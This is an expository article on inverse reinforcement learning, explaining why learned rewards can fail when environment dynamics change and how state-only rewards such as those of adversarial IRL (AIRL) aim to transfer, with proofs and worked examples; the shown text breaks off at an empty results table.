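# Learning rewards from observed states and reusing them when environment dynamics change

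## Inverse reinforcement learning and the transfer problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A learner observes an expert, assumes that the expert acts to maximise some numerical reward, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds the behaviour. IRL is appealing partly because a recovered reward may remain useful after circumstances change and the expert's own way of acting stops working.

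Suppose a four-legged robot has learned to run, and then two of its legs fail. Its task is the same, but its old motor commands no longer move it forward. If its engineers have a function that scores forward progress, they can use it to train a new gait, perhaps one that drags the body along on the two working legs. A record of the commands the healthy robot issued in each posture would help them much less.

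### Markov decision processes and soft-optimal policies

Most work on IRL models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law T(s'|s,a), a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and usually a distribution of starting states. The transition law, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. For the robot, a state lists the body's position, joint angles and velocities, and an action is a set of torques at the joints. In this model, losing two legs changes only the dynamics, so that the same torques now move the body differently.

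A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The action-value Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a and follows the policy from then on:

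Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'.

Q depends on the dynamics T, so a change in T can change which action is best in a state even if the reward stays the same. This is why a policy that was optimal for the healthy robot can be useless for the damaged one.

In a classical MDP there is always an optimal policy that takes a single action in each state. That is awkward for inference, because an observer learns which action came out on top but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that the chosen action does not vary smoothly with the reward or the dynamics. Much of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy, entropy being a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy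 then has a simple form:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where Q now includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. Every action has a positive probability, and better actions are exponentially more likely. If two actions differ by 1 in Q, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 takes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other; with λ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. As λ shrinks towards zero the agent approaches the classical maximiser.

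Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). An observer who watches long enough to count how often the expert takes each action in each state can then calculate how much better one action is than another. The observer cannot determine V from these counts, or how much of an action's advantage comes from immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

### From behaviour to reward

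*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) states the standard version of the inverse problem. The learner has an MDP without its reward, plus either the expert's policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories, and must find the reward that best explains them. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave some of its earliest algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had in mind a machine that learns a skill from a practitioner, as an apprentice does, or a scientist who wants to know what reward a natural system is optimising.

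The claim that rewards transfer better than policies also dates from this period. Arora and Doshi attribute it to Russell, who argued that even a small change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, a route planner can use a reward for road type or safety, inferred from past trips, to compute a route to a new destination. This relies on the hypothesis that this part of the reward stays the same when destinations or road networks change.

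Economics has a similar argument, the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their past decisions can mispredict how they will respond to a new policy. Cao and colleagues draw the parallel with IRL, where a reward that merely fits agents' old behaviour can fail to predict what they will do in a changed environment, so an observer may need the specific rewards they face.

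Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in the classical sense, so it fits any expert. Assuming that the expert is soft-optimal rules out this reward, because an agent with zero reward and an entropy bonus would act uniformly at random, which experts rarely do. But the assumption still allows potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of state and leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

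### Imitation without a reusable reward

A learner that only has to reproduce the expert's behaviour does not need to infer a reward. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that gives high probability to the expert's recorded action in each recorded state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. IRL would instead look for a reward that makes turning right there worthwhile.

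Cloning is fragile even where the dynamics stay the same. A small error takes the learner into a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more errors. New dynamics make this worse. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a stylised case in which the cloned policy copies the expert exactly in every state the expert visits and picks actions uniformly at random elsewhere. Moved directly into a new environment, this policy can behave meaninglessly and may violate any constraints the new environment imposes.

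Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a stronger imitator and a more instructive contrast. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observed that many IRL algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop, at great expense, and asked why anyone who only wants to imitate should pay for a reward. GAIL trains two models against each other. A discriminator receives pairs of states and actions and estimates the probability that each pair came from the expert; the policy earns more for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Write ρ_E(s,a) and ρ_π(s,a) for the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce each pair. The best possible discriminator is then

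D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)).

In the version described in *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Once the policy has succeeded, the frequencies ρ_E and ρ_π are equal, so D is 0.5 for every pair and the reward is zero everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) rejected GAIL's discriminator as a source of rewards for this reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A damaged robot trained from scratch on a constant reward would have no incentive to move forward. In practice, discriminators don't reach the optimum, but the remaining signal reflects the gap between the expert and one particular policy, which makes it a poor guide to the task.

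None of this is visible in the original environment. On a simulated four-legged "ant" with all its legs working, Fu and colleagues found that GAIL imitated the expert slightly better than their own IRL algorithm did, scoring 1,359 compared with 1,239. The expert scored 1,538.

### Re-optimisation and transfer error

To reuse a reward, the learner first infers it from demonstrations in an environment M. It then freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it in an environment M', which has the same states, actions and true reward as M but different dynamics. Freezing the reward and training the new policy are together called re-optimisation. Fu and colleagues tested re-optimisation on the ant, disabling and shrinking two of its front legs between inferring the reward and training the new policy.

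Freezing the reward makes the test much harder. Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward estimate and improving the policy against the current estimate, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes. A policy trained this way has learned from a long sequence of changing rewards, so its success is weak evidence that the final reward alone could train a new policy from scratch.

The natural measure of success is the true return that the new policy gives up. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one and T' the dynamics of M'. Then

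transfer error = (value under r of the best policy for r in T') − (value under r of the best policy for r̂ in T').

Both terms use the true reward, and the learned reward r̂ affects only the policy trained on it. If the best two-legged gait covers 100 metres and the gait trained on r̂ covers 70, the transfer error is 30 metres. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) takes the largest such loss over a set of dynamics and includes the entropy bonus in the values.

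Comparing r̂ with r number by number is simpler but misleading, as Arora and Doshi explain. Two rewards that differ at only a few state-action pairs can produce very different behaviour, while multiplying a reward by ten in a classical MDP greatly changes its values but leaves its optimal policies the same. They also recommend measuring a loss in value, which they call inverse learning error, though they define it for the expert's own environment. A reward may produce no loss there and a large loss under changed dynamics, for example when it works perfectly on four legs but is useless on two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one transition law is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward under another. Even when the two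 laws are close, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be nearly accurate.

Computing transfer error requires the true reward, so experimenters usually write a reward themselves, train an artificial expert on it and hide the reward from the learner. With a human expert, they have no such reward and cannot compute the error.

### State-only rewards and state-only demonstrations

The phrase "state-only" has two meanings in this literature. A state-only reward is a function r(s) of the current state, not the action or the next state. State-only demonstrations record the states an expert visited but omit the actions. Either can occur without the other. Fu and colleagues fitted state-only rewards to demonstrations that included actions. Burnwal and colleagues describe a variant of GAIL that uses no action data but scores pairs of successive states, so its training signal depends on more than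 the current state.

The argument for a state-only reward is that a more flexible function might absorb the original dynamics. Without the restriction, the algorithm that Fu and colleagues studied converges on Q(s,a) − V(s), which scores each action by how good it was under those dynamics. For the robot, that amounts to rewarding the torques of a four-legged run. A state-only reward does not take torques as an input. It can reward forward speed, but it may also reward postures typical of the old gait, since joint angles are part of the state. If the true reward includes a penalty for effort, r(s) cannot in general express it.

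State-only demonstrations are also attractive for more practical reasons. Video of a person does not record joint torques. When an engineer guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot can log both angles and torques, but Burnwal and colleagues note that such demonstrations are hard to collect and sometimes impossible. In other cases the actions are available but come from a different body, as when a wheeled robot learns a route from a legged one. Even two robots of the same make may behave differently because of a mechanical fault, a weak battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor. Methods that copy actions assume that expert and learner share the same actions and transition probabilities, and this assumption fails when a slow robot learns from a fast one.

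Leaving out the actions also loses information. A learner that sees only states can estimate how often the expert moves from s to s', which is the sum over actions of T(s'|s,a)π(a|s). This sum depends on both the expert's choices and the dynamics. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the learner cannot tell from states alone which of them the expert preferred.

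Researchers have taken three approaches to keeping a learned reward useful when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues propose making the reward a function of state alone, so that it cannot encode which actions were good only in the old environment. Cao and colleagues, like Villin and colleagues, propose observing the expert pursuing the same reward under several sufficiently different dynamics, and keeping only rewards that explain the behaviour in all of them. The third approach is to make the learning method itself robust to changed dynamics, without trying to identify the true reward.

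## Why one environment's demonstrations fit many rewards

Many rewards fit an expert's behaviour in a single environment, even if the observer knows the expert's exact policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the entropy weight λ. Some of these rewards produce quite different behaviour when the dynamics change. Advocates of all three approaches to transfer accept this but disagree about how to solve it.

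### Potential shaping

One source of the ambiguity is potential shaping, which began as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. When a task gives a reward only at the end, a designer may add smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent. The agent may then learn to collect these bonuses instead of finishing the task. If a robot earns a point each time it enters a doorway, it can score more by repeatedly stepping in and out than by walking through. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that are not differences in a potential. They proved that adding bonuses of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential Φ.

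To see why, add up the bonuses that an agent collects as it moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. The robot therefore loses on leaving the doorway what it gained, after discounting, on entering it. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). (If the episode ends, the designer must set Φ to zero in the terminal state to get the same result.) Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so its ranking of policies does not change.

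This argument applies to each path separately, so it holds under any transition law. Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference doesn't change. The action probabilities of a soft-optimal agent depend only on that difference, and Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that shaping preserves soft-optimal policies too. Rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. In their maze experiments, the calculation of optimal values converged faster with a shaped reward at every maze size they tried, and the improvement was greater in larger mazes.

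### A reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for rewards of the form r(s,a). Writing out Q in the identity λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s') + V(s).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. One might hope that only the true V would make the equation work, but Cao and colleagues proved that any function v of state will do. For each v there is exactly one reward,

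r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s') + v(s),

that makes the observed policy soft-optimal and has v as its value function.

The part that needs proof is that an agent facing this reward really would have the value function v. Let g(s) be the gap between the agent's actual optimal value and v(s), divided by λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for soft-optimal values gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s'|s,a)g(s')),

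where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Both sums are weighted averages, so the right-hand side can never exceed exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this means that max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same reasoning in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere.

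Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent values. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the observer has 400 unknowns and 300 observed values, so 100 numbers are undetermined. More demonstrations cannot reduce this number, because the count already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly.

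One of these free numbers doesn't affect optimal behaviour, because adding a constant c to v just raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. This holds under any dynamics, as long as the process never terminates. The other |S| − 1 can change which behaviour is optimal when the dynamics change.

Setting v = 0 gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), a reward that is just a record of the expert's habits. The formula does not contain the transition law, and by the theorem the old policy is soft-optimal for this reward under every transition law. An engineer who re-optimises it for a damaged robot will get the healthy robot's policy back, as if by perfect behaviour cloning. The unrestricted algorithm of Fu and colleagues converges to this same reward, which equals Q − V. Cao and colleagues add that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume a constant value function, as though the expert cared only about immediate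 reward.

### When two actions swap their effects

For example, suppose an agent starts in state S, where action x leads to state G and action y leads to state H. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving G or 0 for leaving H, and the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the optimal values are 0.9 in S, 1 in G and 0 in H, and the best action in S is x.

Now shape the reward, using these optimal values as the potential Φ:

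- r(S,x) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- r(S,y) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9
- leaving G pays 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- leaving H pays 0 + 0 − 0 = 0

An agent trained on the shaped reward in the original environment still chooses x. If the two actions then swap effects, x leads to H and y leads to G.

| Action in S | Shaped return, before and after the swap | True return before | True return after |
|---|---|---|---|
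| x | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| y | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent should now take y. But the shaped reward still penalizes y by 0.9 and does not penalize x, so an agent trained on it takes x and earns 0. The transfer error is 0.9, the most the agent could have earned.

This result is consistent with the cancellation argument, which holds under any dynamics as long as the shaping depends on s', the state the agent actually reaches. In that form, the shaped reward is 0 for moving from S to G and −0.9 for moving from S to H, whichever action the agent used. After the swap, x would give −0.9 and y would give 0, so the agent would correctly switch to y. The problem came from storing the shaping in a table over states and actions. Each entry contains the average γ Σ T(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s), calculated with the old transition law, and does not change when the dynamics do. Cao and colleagues note that averaging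 over next states in this way loses no generality for a fixed MDP, but it does matter when the MDP changes.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose the dynamics change from T to T'. Shaping that used T' would be harmless, so only the difference between the two averages matters. An agent trained on the folded reward will behave as if the true reward had an extra term:

γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)]Φ(s').

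In the example, this term adds 0.9 to x and subtracts 0.9 from y, more than enough to reverse the true advantage of y. Adamczyk and colleagues derived the same term for the case where Φ is the optimal value function, and proved that adding it to r(s,a) keeps the old policy optimal under the new dynamics. They considered this useful because they wanted to reuse old solutions. In IRL, it means that a learned reward can fit the expert perfectly and still favor the old policy after the dynamics change, even when the true reward favors a different one.

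### Rewards that depend on the next state

Learning a reward r(s,a,s') that keeps the next state as an input avoids folding, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it creates a different ambiguity, which they named S'-redistribution. For any state and action, the rewards for the possible next states can change without affecting Q, or any policy calculated from it, provided that their average under the training dynamics, Σ T(s'|s,a)r(s,a,s'), stays the same. This is because Q depends on the reward only through that average. They proved that a soft-optimal policy determines r(s,a,s') only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

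A transition that is impossible in training has probability zero in the average, so its reward can be any number. In the example, x never took the agent from S to H before the swap, so the demonstrations give no information about r(S,x,H), which the learner needs after the swap. The harmless version of the shaped reward sets this entry to −0.9. A reward that sets it to 50 fits the expert equally well, but an agent trained on that reward after the swap would take x. On the 100-square grid, r(s,a,s') has 40,000 entries, and the policy still supplies only 300 values.

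Transfer can fail even when the new environment contains no new transitions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, illustrates this with a grid that wraps around at its edges. In training the ground is slippery: an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. In the new environment every move goes exactly where the agent intends. Consider two rewards:

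- Reward A pays 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one.
- Reward B pays −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left.

Both rewards are 0 for a straight step up or down. On slippery ground, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same expert. On firm ground, an agent trained on reward A goes right, while one trained on reward B goes left.

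### When ambiguity matters

An ambiguous reward may still be good enough for its purpose. Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data a learner would see, such as the expert's policy in the training environment. Let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the user wants from it, such as the set of optimal policies in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

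f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must give the same result in use.

Whether the test succeeds depends on the intended use as well as the data. Suppose f is a soft-optimal policy. If g gives the optimal policies in the same environment, the test succeeds. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that all rewards that fit the expert rank every policy in that environment in the same order, including the bad ones. If g gives the optimal policies under different dynamics, the test fails, as it did when x and y swapped.

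State-only demonstrations are at least as ambiguous about the reward as the full policy, because the policy and the dynamics together determine how often each sequence of states occurs. If several rewards fit the full policy, state-only demonstrations can't distinguish between them either.

Richer feedback helps with only part of the problem. Skalse and colleagues also consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes random mistakes that follow a known pattern. With unlimited comparisons, a learner could work out the reward of every transition that is possible in training, and so distinguish reward A from reward B on the slippery grid. It still could not determine r(S,x,H), because that transition never happens in training and so never appears in the behaviour being compared.

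### How badly transfer can fail

Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can fit an expert's behaviour exactly under one transition law and be arbitrarily wrong under another. For any true reward, any two transition laws T and T', and any table of numbers L(s,a), some reward r(s,a,s') fits the expert's behaviour under T exactly but has an average value of L(s,a) under T' at every state-action pair where the two laws differ. At each such pair, the average of r(s,a,s') must equal the true reward's average under T and L(s,a) under T'. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

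Skalse and Abate measure the problem with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and reaches its maximum of 1 between a reward and its exact opposite. They prove that for any expert policy and any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, the rewards that fit the expert include pairs whose distance after the change is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. They also prove that a learner with a slightly wrong model of the expert's dynamics loses the guarantee of correct optimal policies, even in the original environment.

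Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because the bonuses in potential shaping cancel only if the agent discounts with the same γ used in the shaping. Suppose shaping at γ = 0.9 adds 90 to the reward for one step and subtracts 100 from the reward for the next. The two cancel, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. At γ = 0.8, the agent gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 from taking that route, which may be enough to change its choice.

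These worst-case results show that the data do not rule out terrible rewards, but they don't show whether an algorithm would select one. When the dynamics change only slightly, such rewards must have extreme values. Suppose an action leads to two states with probability 0.5 each in training, and with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 afterwards. For its average reward to go from 0 to 10, the reward must be 500 in the first state and −500 in the second. An algorithm that favors small or simple rewards would be unlikely to select these values. Skalse and Abate allow the test to be restricted to simple rewards if the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards.

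The swapped-actions example is harder to dismiss because a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose the true reward over the misleading one. Each has a single nonzero entry. The true reward gives 1 for leaving G, and the misleading one gives −0.9 for taking y in S.

### Restricting the form of the reward

The theorems about new dynamics rely on rewards that depend on the next state. If the learner considers only rewards of the form r(s,a), S'-redistribution cannot change the reward, and both papers note that their strongest negative results no longer apply. This restriction makes sense only if the true reward also has this form.

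Restricting rewards to the form r(s,a) does not remove folded shaping, which is potential shaping followed by averaging over the next state. Potential shaping alone usually produces a reward that depends on s', which the restriction forbids. In their appendix, Skalse and colleagues treat shaping and averaging separately and conclude that in most MDPs the restriction leaves fewer ways to shape a reward. Skalse and Abate point out that the combination turns one r(s,a) into another for every potential Φ. This agrees with the count by Cao and colleagues, in which |S| numbers remain free.

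A second environment can reduce this freedom, because the same r(s,a) would have to fit the expert under two different transition laws. Another option is to restrict the reward further, to a function r(s) of the current state. The misleading reward in the swapped-actions example gives x and y different rewards in the same state, so r(s) could not represent it.

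## First view: make the reward a function of state alone

Under a state-only reward r(s), any preference between two actions in the same state must come from the states they lead to. Such a reward also has far fewer unknowns, only 100 on the 100-square grid, while the expert's policy gives 300 values. Having more values than unknowns makes a unique answer possible but does not guarantee one.

Fu and colleagues built adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) around this restriction and stated conditions under which the algorithm recovers the true reward from a single environment, up to an added constant. When those conditions hold, an engineer does not need to collect demonstrations from a damaged robot or predict which legs will fail.

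### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a discriminator, but it fixes the discriminator's form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the algorithm can calculate exactly, and f is a learned function. In 2016 Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed a discriminator of this kind for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly, because estimates based on whole trajectories vary widely between samples and the discriminator easily overfits. They applied the formula to single steps instead.

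The policy earns log D − log(1 − D) for each step, as in GAIL. Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, this reward simplifies to

f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so training the policy is ordinary soft reinforcement learning with f as the reward and an entropy weight λ of 1. Training the discriminator raises f on steps more common in the expert's data and lowers it on steps more common in the policy's. Fu and colleagues show that when the policy is soft-optimal for the current f, this update follows the same gradient as maximum-entropy IRL, which fits the reward to make the expert's trajectories as likely as possible.

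If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. In GAIL this leaves a reward of zero. In AIRL, D = 0.5 means that exp(f) equals π(a|s), which by now is the expert's own policy π_E, so

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The second equality is the identity for soft-optimal policies with λ = 1. Q − V is called the advantage of the action. If the expert takes the better of two actions 80% of the time, f is −0.22 for that action and −1.61 for the other.

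So AIRL's f is still informative after training, but only about how the expert behaved. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores every action against what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. In a maze where a wall blocks the right-hand route, the advantage rewards turning left, and it still does so after the wall is moved.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

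Simply replacing f(s,a) with a function of state would not work. The expert's log-probabilities differ between actions in the same state, and no function of s alone can match them, so the discriminator could never fit the expert. AIRL gets around this with two learned functions, g and h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. They allow f to differ between two actions, but only if the actions lead to different states. After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward and throws h away.

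The reason for this particular split is clearest when the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action in a state leads to one known next state s'. If the true reward is r(s), the advantage is then

Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

This has the same form as f, so setting g = r and h = V fits the expert perfectly. In the maze, g would then mark the goal, while h would record that the left-hand passage is a good place to be because it leads there. What the learner has picked up about the position of the wall is in h, the part that the engineer discards. (When transitions are random, f uses whichever next state actually occurred, which makes it a one-sample estimate of the advantage.)

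The training loop has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the training environment and record its states, actions and next states.
2. Adjust g and h by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's.
3. Calculate the reward f − log π for the policy's transitions.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then return to step 1.

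None of these steps uses the transition probabilities. The learner only needs to be able to act in the training environment, so the method can be used on simulated robots without a table of their dynamics.

Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one, to make the reward more suitable for re-optimisation. A reward that only has to separate the expert from the latest policy can lose the signal that corrected earlier, weaker policies, and a new policy trained from scratch will need that signal. In their continuous-control experiments, they used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h.

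### From one environment to every environment

As shown above, g = r is one way to fit the expert. For transfer, it needs to be the only way, apart from differences that don't affect behaviour. Fu and colleagues formalize this goal by calling a learned reward r' disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of transition laws, if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every law in the set.

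The training environment must also satisfy a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

In their Theorem 5.1, the true reward r(s) depends only on state and the training dynamics are decomposable. Under these conditions, if IRL finds a state-only reward r'(s) that produces the same soft-optimal policy as r in the training environment, then r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

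The proof is short when transitions are deterministic. Two soft-optimal policies are the same exactly when their action-values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. Call this amount b(s), and write Q' and V' for the values under r'. Then Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − b(s), and it follows that V'(s) = V(s) − b(s). If action a leads from s to s', there are two ways to write Q'(s,a):

- from its definition, r'(s) + γV'(s') = r'(s) + γV(s') − γb(s')
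- from its relation to Q, Q(s,a) − b(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − b(s)

Setting them equal and cancelling γV(s') gives

r'(s) − r(s) = γb(s') − b(s).

The left-hand side does not depend on the action. The right-hand side therefore can't depend on it either, so b must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. In other words, b is equal in any two linked states. Decomposability links all the states, so b is some constant c everywhere, and r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. Such a constant is harmless as long as the agent's behaviour cannot make an episode longer or shorter. (The theorem as stated also covers random transitions, but there the same step only restricts the average of b over next states, and the proof can fail.)

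Applying the same reasoning to AIRL's own formula shows what the algorithm learns. At the optimum,

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Collecting the terms in s on one side leaves γ[V(s') − h(s')] on the other, so V − h must have the same value in all linked states. Therefore h is the true value function and g the true reward, each up to a constant. This result assumes, but does not prove, that adversarial training reaches the optimal f.

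Transfer can fail without decomposability. Suppose the 100-square grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent has to step to a neighbouring square on every turn. From a black square it can reach only white squares, and from a white square only black ones, so no black square is ever linked to a white one. Under the proof, b can then take one value on black squares and another on white ones. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 9 to the reward on every black square and subtract 10 on every white one. An agent that starts on black gains 9 and then, after discounting, loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, and this pattern repeats. The extra rewards cancel, so the expert's behaviour does not reveal them. But if the agent can stand still in the new environment, it can wait on a black square and collect the extra 9 on every turn, wherever the real goal is.

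If the expert had also been able to stand still, each square would have been linked to its neighbours and the problem would have disappeared. Fu and colleagues mention adding a stay-in-place action as a remedy for environments in which the agent can keep moving between all the states. They believe all the environments in their experiments meet the condition.

### Is a state-only reward necessary?

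Theorem 5.2 is the converse claim that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of state alone. Fu and colleagues argue for it with a three-state loop. The loop works like the earlier example of swapped actions, except that the agent returns to the start and repeats its mistake on every lap.

This shows that one action-dependent reward fails, and the conclusion extends to all rewards of the form r'(s,a). When every action in state s leads to the same next state, the true reward r(s) gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, so its soft-optimal policy gives them all equal probability. The soft-optimal policy under r' does the same only if r' assigns them all the same reward. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must meet this condition in every state, so it cannot depend on the action.

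The theorem as worded is too strong for rewards that depend on the next state. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to r(s) gives a reward that is not state-only but has the same optimal policies as r under all dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to define a distance between rewards that ignores such shaping. But the exception helps little when a learner has demonstrations from one environment, because S'-redistribution makes r(s,a,s') even more ambiguous than r(s,a).

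Together, the two theorems strongly support restricting the learned reward to a function of state when the true reward depends only on the state. A reward on states and actions can be safe under every change in dynamics only if it does not depend on the action. In a deterministic, decomposable environment, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is safe.

### Random problems with new transitions

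Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on problems small enough that they could inspect every number. Each had 16 states, 4 actions and a randomly drawn transition matrix. The agent started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 for taking any action in state 0, so the true reward depended only on the state. They ran AIRL once with a state-only reward and once with a reward that could also depend on the action.

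The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the action-dependent version recovered a shaped advantage. The experimenters then drew a new transition matrix and trained a new policy on each frozen reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward. The one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

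This result matches the theory's prediction. Both rewards came from the same algorithm and the same kind of data, so the difference in transfer is due to what each reward could depend on. The result also goes a little beyond the proof that AIRL recovers r. That proof assumes deterministic transitions, but with a randomly drawn transition matrix, an action can generally lead to several states.

A similar check in econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation of a software package for estimating such models, recovered the reward less exactly. The synthetic problem also had 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward, and AIRL received 24,000 observations. The learned policy was almost identical to the expert's, but the reward still had a normalised error of about 10%. The package's test of changed transitions kept the old policy, so it does not measure the effect of re-optimising the policy.

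### The maze with a moving wall

The second experiment used a simulated point mass, a dot that the agent pushes around a small two-dimensional maze towards a goal. In training, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left. For the test, the experimenters kept the goal in the same place but moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right. A policy that repeated the training route would run into the wall.

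Fu and colleagues learned rewards in the first maze, froze them, and trained new policies on them in the second. They also moved a GAIL policy into the second maze without retraining it, and tested Finn and colleagues' whole-trajectory method. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Score in the changed maze |
|---|---|
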